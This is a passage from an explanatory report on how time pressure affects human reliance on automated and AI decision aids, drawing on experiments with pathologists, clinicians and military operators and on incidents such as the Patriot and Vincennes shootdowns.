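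Under the current rule, the crew should follow the advisory and not the controller. Because this is decided in advance, pilots don't have to choose which to believe with half a minute left. The rule protects both aircraft only if both crews follow it.

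## What do clinicians do?

Doctors usually have no rule requiring them to follow a computer's advice, as pilots do for collision warnings, so they have to judge each recommendation on its merits. When pathologists had only ten seconds to judge an image, their estimates ended up slightly closer to an AI's than when they had no time limit, but they replaced right answers with wrong ones no more often. In everyday practice, British family doctors have ignored nearly all automatic warnings from their prescribing software.

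### Ten seconds to estimate a tumour

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Twenty-five were qualified pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years' experience.

Pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample before some genetic tests, because these tests work only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. If they overestimate, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting every cell takes too long, so they normally judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

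Each participant judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both sessions, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working program, so its mistakes were real. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the rest.

| | No time limit | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
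| Average error with the AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Normalised weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers replaced with wrong ones | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error of those wrong answers (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |

Participants were more accurate with the AI. The time limit made them significantly less accurate when they worked alone but not when they had the AI, much as Rieger and Manzey found with novices and simulated medical images. But the time limit's effect did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.46), so this is only a hint that the AI protected them from time pressure.

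The ordinary weight of advice can fall below 0 if people move away from the advice, or rise above 1 if they overshoot it. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between 0 and 1:

normalised weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The two versions give the same result whenever the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant (p = 0.017). Moving about halfway toward the advice is reasonable if it is independent and about as good as your own estimate, so neither figure is alarming in itself.

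### The same number of mistakes, but larger ones

Rosbach and colleagues counted how often participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one when the AI's estimate was also wrong. They treated an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Such changes occurred in 38 of the 560 judgements that participants made with the AI, or about 7%. They compare this with a range of 6% to 11% in other medical fields, which they take from *Automation bias*, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011).

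The time limit left this rate unchanged, but the wrong answers were further from the truth. An invented example shows how both can happen. The true share of tumour cells is 15%, a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, and the AI's estimate is 45%. If the pathologist moves 40% of the way towards the AI's estimate, the final answer is 30%, and if they move 60% of the way, it is 35%. Both answers are on the wrong side of 25%, so each counts as one mistake, but the error grows from 15 points to 20.

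If clinicians lean further towards the AI, a few more of their answers should also cross the threshold. The experiment could easily have missed that increase. The results are compatible with a rise of about four percentage points, which would be more than half of the original rate, according to a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent.

The evidence that the errors grew is weak too. The researchers did not test the difference for significance because they had so few cases. Judging by the published spreads, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

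Greater reliance is also unlikely to explain the whole gap. An earlier version of the paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reports that the normalised weight in these cases rose from 0.58 to 0.65. Even if the pathologist and the AI were 100 points apart, an increase of 0.07 would move an answer by only 7 points, but the errors grew by more than 8. The mistakes made under time pressure may have involved images on which the AI's answer was further from the correct one.

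In another 29 cases, participants corrected a wrong answer after the AI gave the right one. If answers are judged only by the 25% threshold, the AI's advice turned more right answers wrong than it corrected, even though it brought participants' estimates closer to the truth on average.

These counts can't show whether participants became less critical, because they leave out the cases in which participants rejected the AI's advice.

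### The AI's influence or a second look?

One advantage of the two-week gap between sessions is that participants had probably forgotten most of their first answers, so they had less reason to stick to them than people who see the advice a moment after answering.

But people often give different estimates when they judge the same image twice, even without advice. No group in this experiment repeated the task without the AI, so some of the changes that look like reliance may be ordinary inconsistency. Some of the improvement in accuracy could also come from practice, because the session with the AI always came second.

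The normalised weight makes this problem worse because it leaves out the direction in which people move. Suppose a pathologist first says 40% and the AI says 60%. Two weeks later, the pathologist ignores the AI and says 36%, which gives a normalised weight of 4 ÷ (24 + 4) = 0.14. In a hurry, they might be less consistent and say 30%, which gives 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25. Their reliance seems to have risen, although they ignored the AI both times and their hurried answer was further from the AI's. The ordinary weights would be −0.2 and −0.5.

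The researchers also used a regression model that does take direction into account, predicting the final answer from the participant's first estimate and the AI's estimate. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the participant's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

That is better evidence, but inconsistency could produce the same pattern. A hurried first estimate predicts less accurately what the same person will think two weeks later, so the model would give it less weight. Some of that weight would shift to the AI's estimate, which also provides information about what the image shows.

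The same difficulty affects a more encouraging result. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first answer, and 0.30 when it was further away. This could mean that pathologists recognised good advice. But people whose first answer was far off would probably have come closer on a second attempt anyway, and the model would count that as following the AI.

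A control group that judged the images twice without the AI would settle much of this. The researchers could calculate how far the control group seemed to move towards advice it had never seen, and subtract that from the movement in the group that used the AI.

### Does experience protect people?

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues divided participants into four bands, from less than 5 years' experience to more than 15, and the normalised weight fell by 0.06 with each higher band, about as much as it rose under the time limit. But only two participants were in the lowest band.

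People who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale, while those who were more confident when working with the AI relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. The second result may mean that confidence made people follow the AI, or that seeing that they agreed with it made them confident.

This analysis left out the time limit, so it doesn't show whether experience protects people in a hurry. The researchers also point out that experienced pathologists may reject accurate advice, so relying less isn't always better.

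*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives clearer evidence that experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

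Experience reduced errors, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The study compared right and wrong suggestions and did not set a deadline. It shows that many experts can follow bad advice even without time pressure.

### A tool that finds evidence but gives no answer

Clinicians also use computers to look things up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues gave 109 people 16 clinical questions, such as whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago can start nicotine replacement therapy. The participants were 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses.

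The participants first answered the questions from memory, then answered them again using a search engine for medical articles, similar to PubMed. They had 3, 6 or 9 minutes to search, depending on the question, and the program ended the search when the time ran out. The study's protocol, *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2019), based these limits on an earlier study in which clinicians took about 6 minutes per question on average. The 3- and 9-minute limits were roughly one standard deviation below and above that average.

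After each search, participants rated whether they had had enough time. The researchers grouped the results by these ratings, not by the three time limits.

| Participants' rating of their time | Right from memory | Right after searching | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 |
| Just enough | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 |
| More than enough | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 |

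(The paper's abstract gives gains of 6% and 32% for high and low time pressure, which do not match these figures.)

The search engine helped people much less when they felt short of time. They corrected fewer wrong answers and more often changed a right answer to a wrong one. The pattern was similar among students, physicians and nurses.

Grouping the results by people's ratings makes it hard to say how much of this the time limits caused. Someone who fails to find an answer is likely to say they needed more time, even after nine minutes. Hard questions would therefore produce both wrong answers and complaints about time. Comparing the 3-, 6- and 9-minute limits would avoid this problem, because the researchers assigned them at random.

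#### Why the missing recommendation matters

Someone with no time to check a recommendation can still adopt it, as Rice's participants seem to have done.

A search engine doesn't recommend an answer, so a doctor who runs out of time before finding the right passage has to rely on their own knowledge, or on a half-read article that may mislead them. With less time, the accuracy of people using a search engine should move back towards what they would have achieved alone, while the accuracy of people who follow an aid that recommends answers should move towards that of the aid.

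The pathologist and search-engine results are consistent with this, but the two experiments used different tasks, people and time limits. A fair test would give people the same clinical questions with either the articles or a recommended answer, and would try several time limits for each.

Which tool is safer under time pressure depends on how good the recommendation is. A search engine can't help someone who has no time to read, but it is less likely to lead many people to the same wrong answer, because each of them has to find and interpret the evidence.

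People may also find it easier to notice that a search has failed. Participants who felt rushed were less confident in their answers, which gave them a reason to be cautious. The pathologists were more confident with the AI than without it, rating their confidence at an average of 3.64 out of 5 compared with 3.30.

Van der Vegt and colleagues suggest that busy clinicians need tools that find information faster, for example by summarising search results. A summary that answers the question would save time, but it would also make the search engine much more like an aid that makes recommendations.

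### When checking is hard work

Clinicians in a hurry gather less information even without a computer's advice. Van der Vegt and colleagues describe a study of 34 general practitioners in Greece, who asked fewer questions about symptoms and examined patients less thoroughly under time pressure. Clinicians using a decision aid would also need time to check its advice, and some kinds of advice take much longer to check than others.

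Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Many human factors researchers had associated it with multitasking. Lyell and Coiera also found it in people doing a single task, usually diagnosis, when checking the aid's advice was complicated. They think the common factor is how much mental effort the decision demands.

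A pathologist, for example, can read an AI's estimate of the percentage of tumour cells instantly, but verifying it properly means counting the cells, which is the work the estimate is supposed to avoid. If Lyell and Coiera are right, a deadline should do more harm in a task like this than in one where a glance is enough to expose an error. This is a prediction from their review, which compares tasks rather than deadlines. They also warn that few studies had tested whether people with an aid made significantly more of these errors than people without one.

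Prescribing aids pose a similar problem, since a doctor may have to consult a drug reference to check whether an alert is right. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which people who verified less made more commission errors. But some people look at the information that proves the aid wrong and still follow the aid. Most of the students who were misled in the life-support experiment did this. More time would help these people only if they used it to think about what they had seen.

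According to Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, researchers have tried to get people to check more carefully by showing them the aid's failures, training them about automation bias and prompting them to verify, with little success. A more accurate aid reduces the total number of errors, but people may then be even less likely to notice the ones that remain.

*Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) reports an experiment on what makes family doctors follow wrong advice when prescribing. The possible influences included time pressure, the difficulty of the case, trust in the aid, and clinical experience. Doctors said what they would prescribe for a described patient and could change their answer after seeing the computer's advice. Wrong advice led some of them to abandon a correct prescription. This shows that a faulty aid is dangerous, but not whether time pressure increases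 the danger.

### Advice from a chatbot

A conversational AI can give a doctor a diagnosis, the reasons for it and answers to further questions. This could make the diagnosis easier to check, but it also gives the doctor more to read, and the reasons may sound convincing even when the diagnosis is wrong.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which Ong and colleagues gave clinicians difficult eye cases to work on with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, the clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification.

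A clinician who feels sure and finds a case easy has little reason to spend scarce time checking it. So a chatbot could discourage people from checking its worst advice, and a deadline might add to the effect. Ong compared working with and without the AI, which can't show whether a deadline adds to it.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using a large language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias, following its advice when it was wrong. This result again concerns the quality of the advice, and doesn't separate its effect from that of time pressure.

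*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also cites Heudel and colleagues, who report that automation bias is particularly strong under time pressure, in ambiguous or rare cases, and when the software makes it easy to accept its advice without giving a reason. These conditions often occur together in medicine. If a doctor accepts a chatbot's diagnosis of an ambiguous case near the end of a busy shift, the ambiguity alone might explain the decision, without any effect of time pressure.

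### What happens at work?

Outside experiments, doctors often reject or ignore computer advice. Research commissioned by a National Health Service programme found that general practitioners took some action in response to only 2% of the alerts from their prescribing software, according to *GPs only act on 2% of computer prescribing alerts, says study* in Pulse, a British magazine for doctors. The researchers thought this was partly because the alerts tended to appear at the very end of prescribing, when the doctor had already chosen a drug.

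Hurried people in Cao's experiment also tended to keep their first answers. Doctors at the end of a short appointment have already made a decision and have little time to reconsider it. They may also have learned that most alerts are unimportant. An earlier analysis of prescribing errors attributed them partly to "alert fatigue", in which people see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them.

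Whether the doctors were right to ignore 98% of the alerts depends on how many of those alerts identified a real danger, which the 2% figure doesn't measure. The figure also doesn't compare busy doctors with less busy ones, so it can't show whether their workload made them ignore more alerts.

Ambulance crews work under more obvious time pressure. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 emergency medical workers in the United States, including nine paramedics, about their work and their views on AI. The workers rarely used AI while treating patients, so their comments about using it during treatment were mostly predictions.

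Nine of the 25 worried that crews, especially inexperienced ones, would rely on AI too much and lose their skills. Fifteen thought it could add to their mental workload or distract them. Four said using it could take too long, particularly if they had to check its answers against another source.

That last concern suggests that people under time pressure may not consult the aid at all, an option that most of the laboratory experiments do not allow. When the advice appears automatically, a hurried person can accept it, reject it or check it, but a paramedic who has to open an app and describe the patient can also decide not to ask for it.

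The crews also described how they handle information they know is unreliable. Nineteen of them said details became distorted on the way from the caller through the dispatcher to the ambulance. One had answered several calls for abdominal pain and found the patient in cardiac arrest. Hou and colleagues say crews have therefore learned to assess every situation for themselves.

They can do this quickly because they have a practised routine for assessing a patient and the patient is in front of them. Several said that under stress they fall back on their training and protocols. They would find it harder to treat an AI's diagnosis the same way if the AI was usually right and its mistakes were not obvious at the scene.

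## What happens in military command tasks?

People planning simulated missile strikes asked a computer for help more often when new orders left them 90 seconds to start again. In a task with uncrewed vehicles, people used advice less accurately when they had less time. But cadets and officers playing drone operators followed wrong advice no more often when they were rushed. Inquiries into real military accidents are weaker evidence about time pressure than they seem, because they examine only decisions that ended badly.

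### Ninety seconds to replan a strike

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruited 18 people, mostly MIT students, for *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009). They analysed the results of 16, because software faults spoiled the data from the other two.

Participants assigned Tomahawk cruise missiles from several ships to a list of missions. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Participants also had to favour high-priority missions, missiles that were more likely to hit, and ships due back in port soon. There were not enough missiles for every mission.

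Participants could match missiles to missions by hand or ask the aid for a plan. The aid's plan always met the firm requirements but was usually not the best possible, and the researchers told participants this during training.

Every participant worked through two scenarios. In one, they had five minutes, which people in a pilot study had found comfortable. The other began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the missions' order of priority, and participants had to replan in the remaining 90 seconds.

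The odds of using the aid were twice as high in the scenario with new orders as in the calm one (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). If half of the planners used the aid at least once in the calm scenario, for example, doubled odds would mean that two-thirds used it in the scenario with new orders, with an interval of 54% to 77%.

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the scenarios. The researchers suggest that the time pressure was too mild to impair it, or that people compensated by using the aid more. A group that had to replan without the aid would have shown which explanation was right.

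They also checked whether people worked differently, using three sequences of actions that made up about 85% of everything participants did. In one sequence, the planner chose a criterion, called on the aid and then evaluated the match it produced. None of the three became significantly more or less common. This is mildly reassuring, because people who had stopped looking at the aid's plans should have completed the sequence that ends in evaluation less often relative to how often they called on the aid. But with only 16 participants, the study could have missed a fairly large change.

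The researchers checked that people used the aid about equally in the first three and a half minutes of both scenarios, so the scenarios were probably similar. But to separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of a new problem, they would have needed a third scenario in which participants got the new orders and another five minutes.

#### What the planners said afterwards

The researchers replayed each session to the participant and asked about it. Several people said they realised afterwards that they should have used the aid once the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Time pressure may therefore have led some people to use the aid and made others forget about it, a difference that the average increase in calls would hide.

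Other participants refused to use the aid. They disliked relying on an unfamiliar method that the researchers had described as imperfect, and thought they could do better by hand. Most said learning how the aid worked wasn't worth the effort. The researchers had the impression that these people had the most trouble with the change of orders, but did not test this.

One participant, an experienced US Air Force officer who was used to planning flights with a computer, accepted the aid's plan as good enough. The participant with the best score under time pressure also trusted the aid, and after the new orders arrived, called up its plan and changed the assignment of a pair of missiles.

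That is close to an ideal use of 90 seconds, but it worked because the aid's plan was always valid. The experiment could not show whether hurried planners would have noticed a plan that broke the rules. Participants were also still learning, since they tended to do better in their second scenario. With more practice, some of those too flustered to use the aid might have turned to it automatically. The researchers also note that Navy strike planners are trained officers who may behave differently.

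### Twelve seconds to choose a vehicle

In Tatasciore and Loft's 2024 experiment with uncrewed vehicles, people worked with an automated aid that could be wrong. When they had 12 seconds rather than 25, they used its advice less accurately and found the work more demanding.

Salatino and colleagues report that people caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds. This fits uncritical acceptance only if people did not also reject more of the aid's correct advice. If they did, they were making more mistakes of both kinds.

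Tatasciore and Loft also varied how much of its reasoning the aid showed. Showing more made people more accurate and led them to trust the aid more, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter time limit.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, attribute this benefit mainly to people accepting right advice, and less to their catching wrong advice. People also became more inclined to agree with the aid, so a display meant to help them check it worked largely by making them more likely to follow it. This helps when the aid is usually right, but gives little protection when it is wrong.

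One reason may be how the display showed the aid's mistakes. In a later version of the task, the fuller display included a graph of the factors the aid had taken into account, such as rain. If the aid had overlooked a factor, that factor's symbol was missing from the graph. To catch the error, participants had to compare the graph with the map and notice the missing symbol.

#### When people can ask for the reasoning

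Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let people decide for each mission whether to see the fuller display, which showed the aid's reasoning. The aid was right 80% of the time. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants asked for the reasoning on 39% and 43% of missions respectively, although the only drawback was the effort of reading it.

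In the first experiment, participants rated each mission's difficulty out of 10 before seeing the advice. The missions on which they then asked for the reasoning averaged 5.5, and the others averaged 3.9. But they asked for it about as often on low-risk missions (37%) as on high-risk ones (40%), even though a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus.

So people chose what to check based on how hard the case looked, and gave hardly any weight to how serious an error would be. Being able to choose did not make them more accurate. Perhaps difficulty didn't predict the aid's errors well, or people opened the display but didn't study it closely enough.

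The researchers then pooled six experiments with this kind of task, including the one that compared 12 and 25 seconds. On average, showing the reasoning helped people accept right advice and decide faster, but it did not significantly help them reject wrong advice.

In the 2024 study with Strickland, 131 students used an aid that was right 75% of the time, and about half of them saw whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the aid was only somewhat confident, these students took longer and rejected more of its advice, both wrong and right. Overall, they did no better than the students who never saw its confidence.

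This is some of the better evidence that people spend extra time on advice that is more likely to be wrong. It also shows the extra time can make them more suspicious of the advice without making them better at judging it. Neither follow-up varied the time limit, so it is unclear whether people would still use their time this selectively if they had only 12 seconds.

### Cadets and obviously wrong advice

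Salatino's experiment with drone operators, described earlier, did not show how often hurried participants agreed with the AI. The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* addresses that question more directly. Military cadets and officers again decided whether to bomb a position, with and without an AI, under high or low time pressure. This time some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong.

Participants were more likely to do the wrong thing when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not increase this effect. Time pressure also had no significant effect on their moral decisions overall. The researchers had expected it to change both.

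This result counts against the idea that people in a hurry generally become less critical of a machine. It comes from a military sample, and it concerns wrong advice, whereas most of the evidence that time pressure increases reliance does not. But obviously wrong advice is the easiest kind to catch at a glance. Someone with four seconds may see that there are no enemies in the picture but miss an error that takes ten seconds of reading to find.

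Officers' earlier answers provide a useful benchmark for the moral scenarios. Five officers rated 128 situations, and a second group of five said whether they would attack in the 55 most difficult ones. The researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer chose to attack. The officers chose to attack only 20% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that the scenarios were hard.

It could also mean that most officers thought holding fire was right. If so, most people with experience would reject an AI's recommendation to attack. The researchers could then compare hurried and unhurried cadets by how often the AI changed their decisions and how far it moved them from the officers' view.

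### Can aircrew check a target in ten seconds?

In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) studied a task that may become common, in which a fighter crew checks targets proposed by accompanying drones. Forty military aircrew, aged about 24 on average, flew a low-altitude route in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, they saw a display with a target and a reference point, and a statement about where one lay relative to the other. They had 10 seconds to say whether the statement was correct. Half the statements were wrong.

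On the first flight, aircrew did about as well as they would have by guessing, with 48% of answers wrong in one group and 51% in the other. One group then practised the judgement on a computer for 45 minutes, with feedback.

| | Errors, first flight | Errors, next day | Response time, first flight | Response time, next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 48% | 25% | 7.5 s | 6.0 s |
| Did not practise | 51% | 43% | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |

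The time limit was 10 seconds throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm it did. Perhaps the crews would still have been guessing if they'd had a minute, since they were also flying the aircraft and the judgement was difficult. But the result shows that less than an hour of practice can turn a useless human check into a very useful one, even with no extra time for each decision. A commander therefore can't tell whether a check is useful just from how long reviewers have.

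### A friendly aircraft classified as a missile

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. According to a U.S. Army Research Laboratory report, friendly aircraft accounted for 18% of Patriot's engagements in the campaign.

Patriot's computer classifies what its radar detects, and the system can run in automatic or semi-automatic mode. In 2017, CNAS, a Washington think tank, published an account by a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s. He describes it as one of the first American weapons that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight.

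According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Tornado inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The track seemed to be heading straight at them. They sent the electronic signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both of the Tornado's crew.

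US Central Command also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The battery crew had little time. A press account reproduced by the AI Incident Database puts the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery when it was hit, which is roughly a minute's flying time. The crew could wait if the track was an aircraft on its way home, but waiting might kill them if it was a missile aimed at their radar. The computer wrongly identified it as a missile, which also gave them a reason to hurry, as a false warning of nuclear attack would.

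The crew did make a check, but it agreed with the computer because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. More time would have helped them spot the error only if they had used it to consult another source. SpaceNews, reporting on a Pentagon advisory panel's findings, says that the military had been unable to combine data from Patriot's radar with data from other sensors on the battlefield.

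Officials blamed several things besides haste. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. He listed the equipment failure, overly broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, and rules of engagement that did not protect friendly aircraft well enough. The advisory panel thought the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets.

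Training may also have contributed. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

### An airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired about seven minutes after it took off.

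The Vincennes carried Aegis, an advanced combat system that tracked aircraft and recorded the data. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but when US Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty examined the recordings, they found that it had been climbing all along. They thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a large part.

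The crew relied too little on the machine's altitude data, although people sometimes cite this case as an example of over-reliance. If the crew had accepted what the system recorded, they would have known that the aircraft was not diving at them. Their error was closer to the filtering people do under time pressure, when they notice what fits the threat they expect and miss the rest.

Better verification would have helped the Vincennes crew, because the correct reading was available on their own ship. Advice to trust automation less in an emergency would not have helped them, though it might have helped the Patriot crew, whose equipment gave them a wrong classification and then showed nothing that contradicted it.

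### Why accidents can't show what haste contributed

Inquiries examined these decisions because people died. The inquiries can establish what a crew saw and did, but they can't show how much time pressure contributed, because that would require a comparison with cases nobody investigated.

An inquiry that looks only at accidents can't show whether haste makes them more likely. In an invented example, air-defence crews make 1,000 decisions, 20 of which end with a friendly aircraft shot down, and the crew was in a hurry in 18 of those 20. If crews were hurried in 900 of the 1,000 decisions, the accident rate was 2% whether they were hurried (18 of 900) or not (2 of 100). If they were hurried in only 500, the rate was 3.6% when they were hurried and 0.4% when they weren't, a ninefold difference.

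Nearly every air-defence decision is urgent, so the first case may be closer to the truth. The 18% figure for Patriot is more informative than a single accident because it counts the other engagements too. But it leaves out the times when a crew doubted the computer and held fire, and it doesn't compare crews who had more time with crews who had less.

Accidents caused by trusting equipment also don't show the harm that distrust can cause. A crew that stops to question a correct missile warning may be killed. Researchers who studied only those cases would conclude that people in a hurry trust their equipment too little.

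A military that keeps recordings could get better evidence by drawing a random sample of all its warnings, including those that led to no incident, and comparing how often crews were right at different levels of urgency. Urgent cases would still differ in other ways, such as how close the target was. As with collision warnings, a simulator experiment that gave some crews more notice than others would avoid that problem.

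### Twenty seconds for each target?

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that before authorising a strike, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly confirming that the person was a man. They also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

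The Israel Defense Forces denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

The military and the officers disagree about what the reviewers did. If the military is right, the 20-second check may have been one step in a longer process. If the officers are right, the review was far too superficial to catch most mistakes. Neither account shows that time pressure was the reason the check was so short.

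A short review can be a result of reliance as well as a cause of it, because someone who already trusts a system will finish quickly however much time they have. In most of the experiments, researchers set the time limit, whereas the 20 seconds here is how long people took. It could result from a quota of targets, an order to accept the system's output, boredom, or confidence in the machine.

What reviewers check also matters. If they only confirm that a target is male, they will catch the system's mistake when it has picked out a woman but not when it has picked out the wrong man. Giving them five minutes for the same check would change little.

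Some experiments suggest that people are easily swayed in decisions of this kind. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified people as enemies or civilian allies in a simulation, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's opinions were random, and they reduced accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian than after identifying someone as an enemy.

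That reluctance might offer civilians some protection, but these participants formed their own view before they received the system's. In the process the officers described, the system identifies a target and the reviewer then decides whether to object, so the reviewer has no earlier judgement of "civilian" to defend.

The military could measure how much a longer review would help by mixing test cases with known answers into the reviewers' work and randomly allowing 20 seconds for some and several minutes for others. No strike would be authorised on the basis of these test cases. Unlike the Patriot crew, the reviewers do not seem to have faced an incoming missile, so their commanders could probably give them more time if it helped.

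## How does a head of government's decision differ from the tasks tested?

A head of government usually has more time than the people in these experiments and a staff to check things, and can often wait before deciding. All three should lower reliance on a machine. Other differences could raise reliance, or could either raise or lower it. A leader may be making a kind of decision they have never made before, without knowing how reliable the advice is, and one kind of mistake may be far worse than the other.

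### Minutes or days instead of seconds

Many of the experiments gave people less than 30 seconds. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that a president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation after a Soviet launch, according to Unredacted's blog post *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012).

Having minutes instead of seconds doesn't by itself suggest that a leader will rely on a machine less, because time pressure depends on how long the task needs. Three minutes is more than enough to inspect a suitcase, but it is very little time to decide whether to fight a nuclear war. Even the programmers who had an hour gave the AI more of their work than those who had four hours.

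Many crises last days, which leaves time for checking but may also leave a leader short of sleep. A follow-up to the life-support experiment, published by the same team in 2011, included tired participants. Thirty-two engineering students worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until late in the second session, when it got one wrong. Half of the students encountered this error in the daytime and half at night.

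Seven of the 16 daytime students followed the wrong diagnosis, but only 1 of the 16 tired students did. The students checked more carefully at night, taking an average of 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6 during the day, and opening 97% of the readings they needed instead of 92%. The researchers think tired people tried to make up for being tired by taking more care.

On this evidence, tiredness should lower reliance on automated aids, but the groups were small and the students had no fixed deadline. They made time for extra checking partly by responding more slowly to a minor task. A tired leader with three minutes left may want to check more but not have time. One night without sleep may also affect people differently from a week of short nights.

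### One decision instead of hundreds

Laboratory participants typically make dozens or hundreds of similar decisions, and some learn after each one whether they were right. The students in Rice's two-session experiment seem to have kept complying with the aid because complying had worked. A leader who faces a type of decision for the first time has had no chance to form that habit, which should lower reliance on the aid.

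But people aren't always careful with a decision they face only once. In the 2012 life-support experiment, many of the students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, which came after a long run of correct ones. A leader whose daily briefings have nearly always been right might likewise trust an unusual one that is wrong.

A history of false alarms should have the opposite effect, as it may have with doctors and prescribing alerts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* quotes Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, who said after a false warning in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence". He was disturbed by how complacently people handled them.

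### Advice of unknown reliability

Researchers often tell participants how reliable an aid is. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with an engine on fire. The computer indicated that one engine was on fire, and the gauges indicated the other. Across 18 choices, the researchers varied the stated reliability of each source from 50% upwards. The students mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no general preference for the computer.

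Students operating a simulated cockpit did much worse. The researchers told them that an automated monitor could be wrong but the other instruments never were. The students even underestimated the monitor's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. Yet they followed, on average, 3.9 of the six instructions that the instruments contradicted.

Skitka concludes that people in the cockpit task failed to look at the other instruments, since people who had both sources in front of them weighed them sensibly. If that is right, putting the contrary evidence beside a system's output will help a leader more than a warning that the system is imperfect. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the cockpit students were also busy steering, while the others only had to answer questions.

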